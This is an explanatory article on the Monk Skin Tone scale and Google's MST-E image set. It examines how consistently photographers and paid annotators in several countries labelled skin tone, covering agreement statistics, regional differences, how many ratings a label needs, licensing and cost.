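# How consistently people label skin tone: Ellis Monk's work with Google and the MST-E image set

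## The Monk scale and the MST-E photographs

Skin tone annotation means recording how light or dark a person's skin appears in a photograph, usually by picking one colour from a fixed scale. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of computing that deals with images, collect these labels to check whether their systems work equally well for everybody. One scale they use is the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale, which Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, devised and Google published in May 2022. Its ten tones run from MST1, the lightest, to MST10, the darkest.

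Such a scale is of little use if two people looking at the same face choose very different tones. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, studied how much these choices differ ("ML" is machine learning). Five of the six authors worked at Google, and the sixth was Monk. They had photographers and paid annotators in several countries label the same faces, and they released the image set as Monk Skin Tone Examples (MST-E), which has 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people. Annotators' agreement with each other is a separate question from their agreement with Monk, who settled the reference label for each of the 19. Schumann and colleagues did not measure the skin itself with a calibrated instrument, so neither kind of agreement shows whether the labels match the colour such an instrument would record.

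The labels have two main uses. The first is to split a system's error rate by skin tone. For example, a face detector might miss 1% of light-skinned faces and 10% of dark-skinned ones. If nine in ten of the test faces are light, its overall miss rate is only 1.9%, and testers need skin tone labels to find the problem. The second use is to count how many people of each skin tone appear in a collection of images, such as training data, search results or the output of an image generator.

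Interest in this kind of checking grew after 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They had a dermatologist label each face for skin type and found that the software did worst on women with darker skin. Schumann and Olanubi (2023) announced MST-E in *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness*, where they name that audit as the moment the need for good labels became apparent. They say it showed that systems struggled to "detect" darker-skinned people, which is slightly inaccurate because Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification.

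Monk studies colourism, the favouring of lighter skin over darker, which operates within racial groups as well as between them. His slide presentation *Skin Tone, Colorism, and the Limits of Census Categories* cites research that found as much socioeconomic inequality along the range of skin colour among African Americans as between African Americans and white Americans as a whole. A census category cannot show this inequality within a group, because it puts everyone in the group at the same point. The MST scale is for skin tone as other people perceive it, because how a person looks to others affects how they are treated. Monk was a visiting researcher at Google while he worked on the 2023 study.

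### Why ten tones

Before 2022, most computer-vision researchers who labelled skin used the Fitzpatrick scale. Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, created it in 1975 to predict how skin would respond to ultraviolet light during phototherapy. Type I skin burns easily and never tans, while type VI tans profusely and never burns. The scale originally had four types, and Fitzpatrick later added V and VI to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage.

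A doctor determines someone's Fitzpatrick type by examining them or asking about their history of sunburn, which a photograph doesn't show. Arun Vemury, who directs a US government centre for biometric technology, says in a set of slides that all the computer-vision work that applied Fitzpatrick types had actually asked people to judge pigmentation by eye, on a six-point scale that borrowed Fitzpatrick's name. The scale has problems even in dermatology. Schumann and colleagues cite a study in which only 42% of an ethnically diverse group fitted any of the standard definitions. Monk argues that the six colours usually used to illustrate the types cover a narrow middle range, too dark for many light-skinned people and too light for many dark-skinned ones.

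A scale with more colours has existed since 1897, when the anthropologist Felix von Luschan published a chart with 36, but Schumann and colleagues think that is too many. An annotator who has to choose among 36 similar colours works harder, may not see the difference between adjacent tiles, and so may agree less often with other annotators or with an expert. Google's *A closer look at the research to help AI see more*, published with the Monk scale in 2022, similarly describes a 40-point scale as almost impossible for raters to use reliably. Monk told the Harvard writer Clea Simon, in *Lives saved by sociologist’s fix for skin tone bias*, that ten points are "pretty much the breaking point" for consistent use.

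All of this is plausible, but Schumann and colleagues did not test it. They never had the same annotators label the same faces on scales of different lengths. When a reviewer of an earlier version of their paper asked why ten points should be better or worse than another number, they replied that the question was interesting but out of scope. Ten is a practical compromise, and eight or twelve might have worked as well.

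The scale comes in two forms, a row of flat colour patches and a row of shaded spheres in the same ten tones. The shading shows the annotator how each tone looks on a rounded surface under a light, which is closer to how it looks on a cheek. In both forms the colours are a reference, and a face in a photograph will rarely match any of them exactly. The annotator has to decide which tone the person has, allowing for the lighting, shadow and camera.

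Only part of how Monk chose these ten colours is public. In his slides he lists extensive fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and maps of ultraviolet exposure and human skin tone around the world. Google's *Working together to build AI for everyone* adds consultations with experts in social psychology and feedback from members of overlooked communities. According to Reuters' *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias*, he put the palette together in Photoshop and other digital art tools. These accounts are not detailed enough for anyone to derive the same ten colours from them. Schumann and colleagues refer readers to a white paper by Monk on the scale's development.

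Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales*, found little documentation for the colour scales behind large social surveys either. The makers of the Massey-Martin scale, the most common one in big US surveys, reported only that a graphic designer had helped them. When Khan and colleagues measured the lightness of its ten swatches on a range from 0 to 100, the first two were 16 units apart and the eighth and ninth had the same value. They did not measure the MST colours, but Google wrote in its 2022 account that equally spaced colour values were the simple option and that it wanted something closer to the communities colourism affects. The step from MST3 to MST4 therefore need not be the same size as the step from MST8 to MST9, which matters when researchers count a label as "within one point" of another.

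The evidence is better on whether people recognise themselves in the scale. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Monk and Eyee (2024) report a survey of 2,214 people in the United States that they conducted with the Google social psychologist Courtney Heldreth and others. It compared the six Fitzpatrick colours, the ten MST colours and the 40 shades of Fenty Beauty, the singer Rihanna's cosmetics line. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick colours less inclusive than the other two palettes, and people with darker skin, people of colour and women felt this most strongly. The MST scale and Fenty did not differ statistically, so ten well-chosen colours seem to have done about as well as 40. The survey measured only whether people felt represented, and a scale could do well on that and still be hard to apply to a stranger's photograph.

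### Why people label the images, and not software

Paying people to look at faces is slow, and a digital photograph already consists of colour values. The usual way to get a skin tone out of those values is the individual typology angle, or ITA. It uses a standard colour system in which $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. The formula is

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

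The last factor converts the result to degrees. Lighter skin gives a larger angle. Skin with $L^*$ = 70 and $b^*$ = 15 has an angle of about 53 degrees, and skin with $L^*$ = 40 and the same $b^*$ has an angle of about −34 degrees. Researchers commonly sort the angles into six categories, from very light to dark. When an instrument measures the skin under controlled light, the angle correlates with the amount of melanin in the skin.

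Photographs are harder, because a pixel's value depends on the light as well as the skin. If the first person above moved into shade, and $L^*$ dropped to 55 while $b^*$ stayed the same, the angle would fall from 53 degrees to 18 even though the person had not changed. The boundaries between the six categories are also somebody's choice, as Schumann and colleagues note, so some subjectivity remains.

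They also tried a more direct method that other researchers had used to assess image generators. It averages the colour of the skin pixels and picks the MST tone with the nearest reference colour, measured as the straight-line distance between their red, green and blue values. In the first version of the test, software decided which pixels were skin, but it included bits of background and left out parts of faces, especially dark-skinned faces. In the second version, they drew a box by hand around a patch of bare skin in each photograph and averaged only the pixels inside it. The nearest MST tone was still often wrong, and they advise against the method.

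"Wrong" in this test means different from Monk's label. The test was also small and covered only one simple technique, which doesn't correct for the light in the scene. Other researchers have built methods that estimate the lighting first and the skin second, but Schumann and colleagues did not test those. Pixel measurements work much better when the photographer has controlled the light. Khan and colleagues used standardised headshots, with everyone in the same grey T-shirt and with a neutral expression, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the lightness of the skin in the image and the average lightness of the swatches that people chose for it. People did exaggerate, choosing darker swatches than the measured value for dark skin and lighter ones for light skin. So the case for human annotators applies mainly to ordinary photographs, where the lighting isn't controlled.

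The remaining shortcuts also have problems. A trained model could assign the labels, but someone has to label its training data first, and it usually depends on a face detector. If the detector misses dark-skinned faces more often, those people will be missing from the audit meant to reveal the fault. Captions rarely mention skin tone. Schumann and colleagues searched the captions of a widely used collection of 123,287 images and found only 12 that described someone's skin tone, one as pale and 11 as dark. Researchers can ask the people in the pictures only if they can reach them, and the answers show how those people see themselves, which is a different question.

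### How MST-E came about

People who label skin tone need practice on examples with known answers, and researchers studying them need photographs of the same person under different conditions. MST-E was meant to provide both.

The researchers found the models through TONL, a stock photography company that specialises in diversity. They chose 30 candidates from a pool of several hundred, and 19 of them sat for photographs in 2022. The researchers wanted the group to cover the whole scale and to mix ethnicities and gender identities, so that annotators would learn to judge tone separately from race. They did not record anyone's race or ethnicity.

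Each person's session fitted within four hours, too short for their skin to darken or fade with the seasons, so any difference between two pictures of the same person comes from the pose, the light or the camera. The photographers deliberately varied all three. They photographed the models from different angles, in good and bad light, smiling, neutral, frowning and pulling silly faces. Some models wore face masks or glasses in some pictures, and some also recorded a video of themselves talking to the camera.

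One author went through the images and proposed a tone, and Monk made the final decision. Monk also picked the image that best represented each person's skin tone, and these 19 pictures are called the Golden images. The researchers matched each one with a picture of the same person in worse light to create 19 Challenging images. The study uses Monk's decisions as the reference labels for scoring everyone else. Reviewers of the earlier version questioned this arrangement.

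There is one reference label per person, so the whole set rests on 19 judgements. A model whom Monk placed at MST6 counts as MST6 in all of their pictures, including one in which a dim room makes them look like MST8. That follows from what the researchers wanted annotators to learn, which was to see past the lighting to the person. But it means that the 1,515 images are nothing like 1,515 independent examples of skin tone. They are about 80 views each of 19 people, and the 19 are unevenly spread:

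| Tone | People | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST1 | 2 | 179 | 2 |
| MST2 | 3 | 218 | 5 |
| MST3 | 2 | 112 | 5 |
| MST4 | 2 | 187 | 3 |
| MST5 | 2 | 179 | 4 |
| MST6 | 2 | 165 | 3 |
| MST7 | 1 | 76 | 4 |
| MST8 | 2 | 143 | 2 |
| MST9 | 2 | 142 | 5 |
| MST10 | 1 | 111 | 1 |
| Sum | 19 | 1,512 | 34 |

The counts come from the data card, a standard description that Schumann and colleagues published with the set. The images sum to 1,512, three fewer than the stated total, and the videos sum to 34, three more than the stated 31. The data card has no explanation for these differences. Perhaps someone filed three videos under the wrong heading in one of the two counts. A difference of three files would hardly change any result.

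It matters more that MST7 and MST10 have only one person each. An annotator who trains on this set learns the darkest tone from a single face. If annotators later do unusually well or badly on MST10, nobody can tell whether the tone or that person's features, hair or photographs caused it. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that 19 people do not capture every variation in skin tone and ask others to extend the set. They had no plans for a second version themselves, though later datasets have drawn on this one.

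### Who may use the photographs, and for what

All 19 models consented to the release of their images, and TONL gave its permission. Users have to sign in with a Google account to download the set. Every version of the terms from 2023 forbids training machine learning models on the pictures, and the researchers ruled out anonymous access because they worried that someone might do it anyway. Software that reads skin tone from faces could be used for discrimination as easily as for fairness research.

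The 2023 documents contradict each other on other uses. In the main text of their paper, Schumann and colleagues allow research, annotator training and model evaluation (testing a finished system), and they recommend the set for model evaluation. The data card also lists model evaluation as a suitable use. But the statement on dataset use, in an appendix to the same paper, permits "research or annotator-training purposes only", and Schumann and Olanubi gave the same narrower terms in the public announcement. An academic who audits a face detector is probably safe under both wordings, since an audit is research. A company that wants to test a product before launch is less clearly covered.

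The licence is also unclear. The main text puts the images and annotations under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse, including commercial use, as long as the maker is credited. That seems to conflict with the ban on training models and with TONL's "all rights reserved" notice on the pictures. The restrictive reading is safer, and for anyone planning to use the set for model evaluation, it is worth checking the terms on Google's skin tone website, which hosts the current version, before downloading it.

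## Where annotators agreed and where regions differed

Schumann and colleagues ran two studies with these photographs. In the first, ten professional photographers in India and the United States labelled a small selection. In the second, paid annotators in five countries labelled all 1,515 images, and then tens of thousands of faces from an ordinary photo collection. Annotators in the same country agreed well with each other, but the researchers also found differences between countries in the second study.

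### What the intraclass correlation measures

They used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define its simplest form as one variance divided by the total. In slightly different notation, that is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

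Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in tone between people, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among ratings of the same person. If annotators always agreed on each person's tone, $\sigma_w^2$ would be zero and the ICC would be 1. If the ratings didn't depend on who was in the picture, the ICC would be about 0.

If the people in a set of photographs are spread evenly over the ten tones, the variance between them is 8.25. With an ICC of 0.90, ratings of the same person then have a variance of about 0.92, because 8.25 / (8.25 + 0.92) = 0.90. The square root of 0.92 is 0.96, so a single rating typically differs from the person's average by about one tone. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call values above 0.90 excellent and values from 0.75 to 0.90 good.

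If the same annotators, making errors of the same size, labeled a group with more similar tones and a variance of 1.5, the ICC would fall to 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.92), or 0.62, which is only moderate by the same standard. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC can come from too little variety among the people rated. More importantly here, a set of faces chosen to cover the whole scale will tend to produce high values. Monk's 19 reference labels have a variance of 7.9, almost as much as a perfectly even spread.

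Annotators can often disagree on the exact tone even when the ICC is high. In the more recent *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 1,000 people, 100 for each tone. The ICC was 0.939, but on average the annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time. They were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. That may be good enough for a fairness audit that compares light, medium and dark skin, but it is much less reassuring for one that reports a separate error rate for each of the ten tones.

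The ICC also doesn't change if every rating shifts by the same amount, because, as Liljequist and colleagues show, the shift leaves all the variances unchanged. If annotators in one country all labeled three people MST3, MST5 and MST8, and annotators in another all labeled them MST4, MST6 and MST9, the ICC within each country would be perfect even though the two countries disagreed about all three people.

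The difference would only slightly lower an ICC calculated for all the countries together. If the countries' averages had a standard deviation of half a tone, the ICC in the example above would drop from 0.90 to 0.88. Annotators can therefore agree closely within each region even when there are real differences between regions, and finding those differences takes a separate test.

### Ten photographers in two countries

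For the first study, Schumann and colleagues recruited five photographers in India and five in the United States through Gerson Lehrman Group, a company that finds experts for paid consultations. They chose India because they planned to hire annotators there later, and the United States because it was far from India and the company could find a similar panel there.

Earlier studies had used dermatologists as the experts, but in a pilot some dermatologists tried to work out the tone of skin hidden under clothing. A doctor may want to know what the skin is like without a tan, but the MST scale is for describing how a person looks to others. Photographers tended to judge the skin they could see and allow for the lighting. The researchers picked photographers who specialised in people, had corrected skin tones in editing software and seemed most likely to approach the task as intended. This was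 sensible, but the ten were probably more alike in their approach than ten photographers picked at random.

Each photographer labelled 50 images in a session. Nineteen were the Golden images, which Monk thought most representative, and 31 were distractors, similar-looking pictures of other people. About a week later, they labelled the 19 Challenging images, taken in worse light, and 31 new distractors. The gap made it harder to remember earlier answers. But everyone saw the better-lit pictures first, so any effect of lighting can't be separated from the effect of practice. Because of a programming error, the study lost one of the 19 models, apparently one of the two at MST1, which left 18 models and 36 images to compare.

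Agreement within each country was statistically significant for both sets of images. That is a low bar, because the usual test shows only whether agreement is better than none. Koo and Li suggest testing whether it exceeds a level considered good, and using at least 30 varied subjects where possible. They also distinguish two versions of the ICC for cases like this, where the same raters see every image. Only one version counts it as disagreement when a rater always chooses darker tones than the others. Schumann and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

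The researchers compared the countries by running a Mann-Whitney U test on each image. The test pairs each American photographer with each Indian one, 25 pairs in all, and counts how often the photographer from a given country chose the darker tone, with a tie counting as half. If the countries don't differ, the count should be around 12.5.

The largest difference was for Subject 14, a model Monk placed at MST6. In their Golden image, the photographers in India rated the skin tone between MST3 and MST5, and those in the United States rated it between MST5 and MST7, giving a count of 24 out of 25. The count was 22 for the same person's Challenging image, and the photographers in the United States again chose darker tones. The only other significant result was a count of 23 for the Golden image of a person at MST2. That person's Challenging image had a count of 13.5, which is close to no difference.

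Three of the 36 tests therefore reached p < 0.05. The researchers did not adjust for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce about two such results on average (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). If the tests were independent, three or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Subject 14 produced the same difference twice, a week apart, which adds some support, but the same ten photographers judged both times. Schumann and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. Their public announcement, though, illustrated regional differences with Subject 14 alone, and a reader could easily mistake the most extreme of 36 comparisons for a typical one.

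The full results show another pattern, which the paper does not discuss. In the 24 tests on people from MST1 to MST6, the American photographers' ratings leaned darker than the Indian photographers' in 18, lighter in five and neither way in one. In the 12 tests on people from MST7 to MST10, the American ratings leaned lighter in ten, darker in one and neither way in one. The Americans may have stayed closer to the middle of the scale, or the Indians may have made more use of its ends. With five photographers on each side, one or two people's habits could explain all of it. But if the pattern is real, Americans do not simply see skin as darker, and subtracting a fixed amount from their ratings would not make them match the Indian ratings.

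### Annotators in five countries

The second study was much larger. Schumann and colleagues hired professional data annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, and required no expertise in skin. In each country, five people from a larger pool labelled each image, giving 25 ratings per image. Annotators saw a close-up of the person beside the full photograph, which showed the surroundings and lighting and had a box marking where the close-up came from. They chose a tone and recorded which part of the body they had mainly looked at. They could also mark an image as difficult, or skip it if it showed no skin. The researchers mixed the MST-E pictures into a far larger set because annotators who repeatedly saw the same 19 faces might have remembered their earlier answers.

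Since different people labelled different images, the researchers used the simple ICC given above, which treats an annotator's tendency to choose lighter or darker tones as error. They calculated it for the Golden images, for the Challenging images, and "per subject", meaning across all pictures of the same person. The last column below gives the typical error of a single rating implied by each ICC, assuming the ratings were spread about as widely as Monk's 19 labels.

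| Ratings | ICC, lowest to highest region | Typical error, in tones |
|---|---|---|
| Per subject, all images | 0.86–0.94 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Golden images | 0.90–0.96 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Challenging images | 0.82–0.95 | 0.6–1.3 |

These are good results for people without special expertise. Even in the region with the least agreement, the typical error on badly lit pictures was only a little over one tone. One annotator's label is a decent guide to roughly where on the scale others in the same region would place someone, though the next annotator would often choose a slightly different tone.

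The researchers then tested whether the regions differed, using a multivariate analysis of variance, which compares the regions on the ratings of all 19 people at once instead of running 19 separate tests. They report a Pillai's trace of 1.97 (p < 0.05). The average ratings of five regions can differ in at most four independent ways. For each of these, some share of the variation lies between regions, and Pillai's trace is the sum of the four shares. Its maximum is therefore 4, about twice the reported value.

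The trace of 1.97 is hard to interpret because Schumann and colleagues do not report N, the number of sets of ratings compared. Even if the regions didn't differ at all, the trace would average 19 × 4 / (N − 1), which is 1.9 with 41 sets and less than 0.1 with 1,001. The p-value suggests that the differences are more than chance, but 1.97 on its own doesn't show whether they are big enough to matter in practice.

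The trace also does not show the direction of the differences. A trace of 1.97 could mean that annotators in one country chose darker tones for everyone, or that two countries disagreed only about people in the middle of the scale. Charts in an appendix by Schumann and colleagues compare the median labels from different groups of annotators with Monk's. These charts give only a coarse view, because the median of a few whole-number ratings can stay the same while the average moves by a fraction of a tone. The researchers do not list each region's average shift.

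The researchers released the individual ratings, so others could calculate how light or dark each region rated each of the 19 people. Each row in the file gives the person, the image, the region and the chosen tone. However, the data card lists no field identifying the annotator, so nobody can check whether a regional difference comes from most of the annotators there or from a few who rated many images in an unusual way.

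### Faces in ordinary photographs

Nineteen professionally photographed models are a narrow basis for conclusions about other pictures, so Schumann and colleagues repeated the exercise on Open Images, a large public collection of photographs that vary in subject and quality. They randomly selected 41,471 images with at least one face, containing a total of 86,809 faces, and used the same labelling tool. They planned to collect 25 ratings per face, or about 2.2 million ratings.

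The ICC ranged from 0.875 to 0.91 across the regions, and the researchers found no significant difference from the MST-E values. This is probably the best evidence in either study that trained annotators within a region agree, because it covers many more faces. The evidence is weaker for dark skin, because the labels in Open Images are heavily skewed towards the light end of the scale. As the worked example showed, equal ICCs also do not imply equal errors when one set of faces is more varied than the other.

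The regions' ratings again differed significantly. Every region labelled the same faces, so this can't be because one country received pictures of darker people. The size of the difference is less clear. The published paper gives a value of "V² = 0.0766" without defining it. In another version of the text, Schumann and colleagues instead give a chi-square statistic of 74,059, which measures how far the regions' distributions of labels are from identical. Chi-square grows with the amount of data, so with millions of ratings even a trivial difference can produce a large, statistically significant value. If the statistic rests on all 2.2 million ratings, it corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.09, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. That would be a small difference overall, although it could be larger for some tones than for others.

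### Did training teach annotators to discount the lighting?

In the public announcement, Schumann and colleagues say that annotators can learn to give a person the same tone in good light and bad. They report no significant difference between trained annotators' ratings of well-lit and poorly lit images, and the annotators' combined labels were about equally close to Monk's for both.

The high ICC for the Challenging images is weak evidence that annotators discounted the lighting, because it would be just as high if bad light made every annotator choose two tones darker for everyone. The per-subject values are more informative because they cover pictures of the same person in different lighting. If annotators had labelled people according to the light, their ratings of each person would have varied a lot, and values of 0.86 to 0.94 would be unlikely. So the annotators seem to have discounted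 much of the effect of lighting. Lighting may still have made a small difference, which a test on 19 pairs of images could easily miss. The lowest regional ICC also fell from 0.90 on the Golden images to 0.82 on the Challenging ones.

The claim that the annotators learned to allow for lighting is weaker still, because the researchers did not test them before the training and had no untrained group for comparison. People allow for lighting in everyday life without instruction (a friend who steps into the shade doesn't seem to change colour), and the labelling tool helped by showing the whole photograph. The annotators might have done as well before the training. The photographers also agreed with each other in both kinds of light, apparently without training on the MST scale, but they adjust colours for a living, so they are a poor stand-in for untrained annotators.

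Schumann and colleagues also say little about the training. They call it "instructions" in one place and "training" in another, and do not state how long it took or which photographs it used. Training with MST-E is reasonable and may well help, but these studies did not measure how much.

### Region as a stand-in for culture

The researchers attribute the regional differences to culture. They suggest that people in the same place share a mental model of skin tone, formed by what they have seen and experienced there, and that these models vary around the world. Other researchers had already found regional differences in how annotators judge the safety of chatbot conversations.

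Schumann and colleagues recorded nothing about the annotators except their region, partly to protect their privacy. The five groups could therefore also differ in age, gender, ethnicity and the annotators' own skin tone. The researchers' stated limitations include not examining other aspects of annotators' backgrounds, the language of the task or the design of the labelling tool.

Differences in screens could also explain why regions differed. In the announcement, Schumann and colleagues point out that a monitor's settings affect how skin looks on it. If annotators in one country had brighter monitors than those in another, they might choose lighter tones for the same faces, which would look like a cultural difference. Estimated pay also ranged from about $6 an hour in India to $19 in Hungary, and training may have varied from place to place.

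Culture could still be the main cause. But each country had only one group of annotators, so the effect of country can't be separated from other differences between the groups. A second group in each country, hired separately and using calibrated screens, would have shown how much two groups can differ when they share a culture.

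## Combining many judgements into one label

A researcher who wants to publish skin tone labels usually needs one tone per face, even if the annotators disagree. Schumann and colleagues took the median, the middle rating when all are put in order. If five annotators choose MST4, MST5, MST5, MST6 and MST9, the median is MST5. The mean would be 5.8, because the one very dark rating pulls it up. Schumann's team called the median the consensus and compared it with Monk's reference label for the same person.

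They did this for the five photographers in each country, the annotators in each region, and the annotators in all five regions together. They also calculated one median for each person photographed, using the ratings of all that person's pictures, typically about 2,000 ratings.

### How close the medians came to Monk's labels

They scored the medians in two ways. Within-one agreement is the share of medians that lie at most one tone from Monk's label. Average median distance is the gap between the two in tones, ignoring its direction and averaged over all $n$ images:

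$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - t_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is the median for an image and $t_i$ is Monk's label. Both measures are useful because an average can hide a large mistake. If eight people out of ten are each one tone off and the other two are exactly right, the distance is 0.8 and within-one agreement is 100%. If one person is eight tones off and the other nine are exactly right, the distance is still 0.8, but within-one agreement falls to 90%.

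Schumann and colleagues report these results:

| Annotators | Within one tone of Monk | Average distance, in tones |
|---|---|---|
| Photographers in India | 88.9% | 0.78 |
| Photographers in the United States | 83.4% | 0.84 |
| Paid annotators, all five regions | 94.7% | 0.78 in good light, 0.78 in poor light |

The one-point tolerance comes from research on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. In 2021 Matthew Groh of the MIT Media Lab and others compared crowd workers' labels with a dermatologist's and found 71% to 85% within one point. In *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (2022), Groh, Harris and colleagues had three dermatologists label 320 textbook images of skin conditions. Each pair chose the same type for 50–55% of the images but were within one point for 92–94%. Since dermatologists often differ by a point, it is hard to expect closer agreement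 from other annotators.

Being within one point is a loose standard on a six-point scale, though. If the people are spread evenly over the scale, someone guessing at random will be within one point 44% of the time. Groh and colleagues also tested an algorithm based on the individual typology angle. It was within one point of the dermatologists for 69–76% of the images but matched them exactly for only 27–40%. Its labels also correlated much less with the dermatologists' labels than those did with each other.

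Random guessing on ten tones would score 28%. Two of the ten possible guesses count as close for a person at either end of the scale, and three count for everyone else, which gives (2 × 2 + 8 × 3) / 100. Random guesses would be off by 3.3 tones on average, and answering MST5 for all 19 models would be off by 2.4. The average error of 0.78 tones is much smaller than either.

The percentages are based on labels for very few people. The photographers labelled 18 models, so 88.9% is 16 people and 83.4% is 15, with a small rounding error. The Indian photographers' apparent advantage is therefore one person, or two images if the researchers scored both sets of pictures. The paid annotators' 94.7% is 18 people out of 19.

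Exact matches were probably much rarer. For the Indian photographers, an average distance of 0.78 over 18 people adds up to about 14 tones. If the two people outside the tolerance were each two tones off, another ten were one tone off and only six matched Monk exactly. The same calculation for the paid annotators gives five or six exact matches among 19, assuming the distance of 0.78 also applies to the per-person medians. The combined labels would therefore often differ from Monk's exact tones, though this would matter less if the tones were merged into three or four broad groups.

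Random error can't explain most of this gap. If single ratings typically miss by about one tone, the median of 25 independent ratings should miss by only about a quarter of a tone and round to Monk's label for nearly everyone, provided the annotators as a group saw the same tone he did. Poor lighting doesn't explain the gap either, since the distance was 0.78 in both conditions. So for many of these people, the annotators as a group seem to have settled on a slightly different tone from Monk's, and hiring more annotators would not change that.

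### Did mixing the regions help?

In the public announcement, Schumann and colleagues say that geographically diverse annotators are important for getting close to "ground truth". Their results show that the labels from a geographically mixed group are close to Monk's. To show that the mixture is the reason, they would have to compare this group with groups of the same size from a single region.

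They report that each region on its own had an average distance from Monk's labels of less than one tone, in both kinds of light. The mixed group's distance was 0.78, so mixing regions can have improved on any single region by at most 0.22 of a tone. One or two regions may have been closer to Monk on their own than the mixed group was. The five photographers in India had the same distance as the whole mixed group, although they labelled one model fewer.

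The appendix has confusion matrices, which count how often each of Monk's labels coincided with each median. They could be used to compare the mixed group with single regions, but with 19 people they can reveal only a large gain from pooling. If one region's medians were more than one point off for two people and the mixed group's for one, agreement within one point would rise from 89.5% to 94.7%, and a difference of one person could easily be luck. Schumann and colleagues report no test of whether pooling improved accuracy. A fair comparison would also need equal numbers of ratings, because the mixed group has 25 per image and each region has five.

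### How many ratings are enough

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 that predicts how reliability rises when researchers average more measurements. If $r$ is the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rating, the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings is

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Averaging $k$ independent ratings divides the variance of their errors by $k$ but doesn't change the variance between the people being rated, so the average has a higher ICC than a single rating. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), one of the works that Schumann and colleagues cite for this step, calls this higher figure the correct unit of reliability for combined annotations.

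The lowest regional ICC in the study was 0.82, for the Challenging images. The formula raises this to 2.46 / 2.64, or 0.93, with three ratings, 0.96 with five and 0.98 with ten. If the people being labelled vary in skin tone as much as the MST-E models, the typical error falls from 1.3 tones with one rating to 0.8 with three, 0.6 with five and 0.4 with ten. These figures are slightly optimistic for skin tone labels, because the formula applies to averages, and medians usually vary a little more.

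Even in the worst case, three ratings reach 0.93, which most researchers would call excellent, so the formula alone is a weak reason to collect ten.

The formula covers only random error. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which applies it to a panel of AI judges, states that the added raters must be interchangeable with the existing ones. Differences between families of judges do not shrink as the formula predicts. The same problem arises with human annotators if those in one region share a tendency to choose lighter or darker tones.

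Suppose Monk labels someone MST6 and annotators in region A tend to see this person as two tones lighter. The ratings below are invented.

| Annotators | Invented ratings | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Five from region A | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Ten from region A | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 |
| Two from each of regions A, B, C, D and E | 4, 4; 5, 6; 6, 6; 6, 7; 5, 7 | 6 |

Doubling the number of annotators in region A makes its label more stable, but the label stays at MST4. The mixed group reaches MST6 because annotators in the other four regions see the person differently. If the annotators had instead given 4 and 4 in region B and 4 and 5 in region C, close to region A's view, the mixed median would have been 4.5. A mixed group's median therefore depends on which regions are included. The study's five countries include none in North America or East Asia, so their median is not a world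 average.

With an even number of ratings, the median can fall halfway between two tones, as the 4.5 does. Whoever runs the project then needs a rule for rounding it.

### The advice, and what it costs

Schumann and colleagues recommend five annotators for a clear image, one in each of five regions, and ten for a difficult image, two in each region. They think five are also enough when the label is for a person and combines several pictures. The usual total is three. They suggest using ten if image quality is unknown, and keeping only images with good or acceptable lighting if the budget is limited. The announcement recommends ten without making these distinctions.

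Some direct evidence suggests that three ratings are too few. Groh and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from a very large set of crowd ratings and compared each sample's average with one dermatologist's labels. The correlation was 0.74 with three ratings and 0.84 with twelve. Another twelve ratings added only 0.02, and the curve levelled off near 0.88. These were Fitzpatrick labels for pictures of skin disease, from crowd workers who had not passed a test for the task, so the best number of ratings for MST labels may be lower. But the results fit the argument above, since the correlation rose quickly at first and extra ratings didn't close the remaining gap.

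Some recent projects have fewer than three annotators label each person. Matias and colleagues had one annotator label all 3,564 people in their dataset, and two others checked 1,000 of them. Using one annotator avoids differences between annotators, but any tendency that person has towards lighter or darker tones affects the whole dataset.

But Schumann and colleagues also suggest that developers who know where people will use a system might hire annotators from that region, who may understand the local context better. They call this a hypothesis that needs more careful study. The suggestion fits Monk's aim of recording skin tone as other people perceive it. For a product used only in Brazil, the view of annotators in Brazil may matter more than a median that also includes annotators in Hungary and Ghana.

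However, local labels are harder to compare across regions. If annotators in two countries use MST7 for different skin tones, the two countries' error rates for MST7 describe different groups of people. A mixed group of annotators seems better for a dataset that researchers will use in many places, and local annotators for a system with one known audience. A team that can afford several annotators per region can delay the choice by recording each annotator's region and calculating both the regional and overall medians later.

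Collecting ten ratings per image is expensive. Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on the paid annotators. If that covered the planned 25 ratings for each MST-E image and each of the 86,809 faces in Open Images, each rating cost about 35 cents. At that price, labelling 100,000 faces would cost roughly $106,000 with three ratings each, $177,000 with five and $353,000 with ten. The photographers cost about $5,000 for 1,000 ratings, or $5 per rating.

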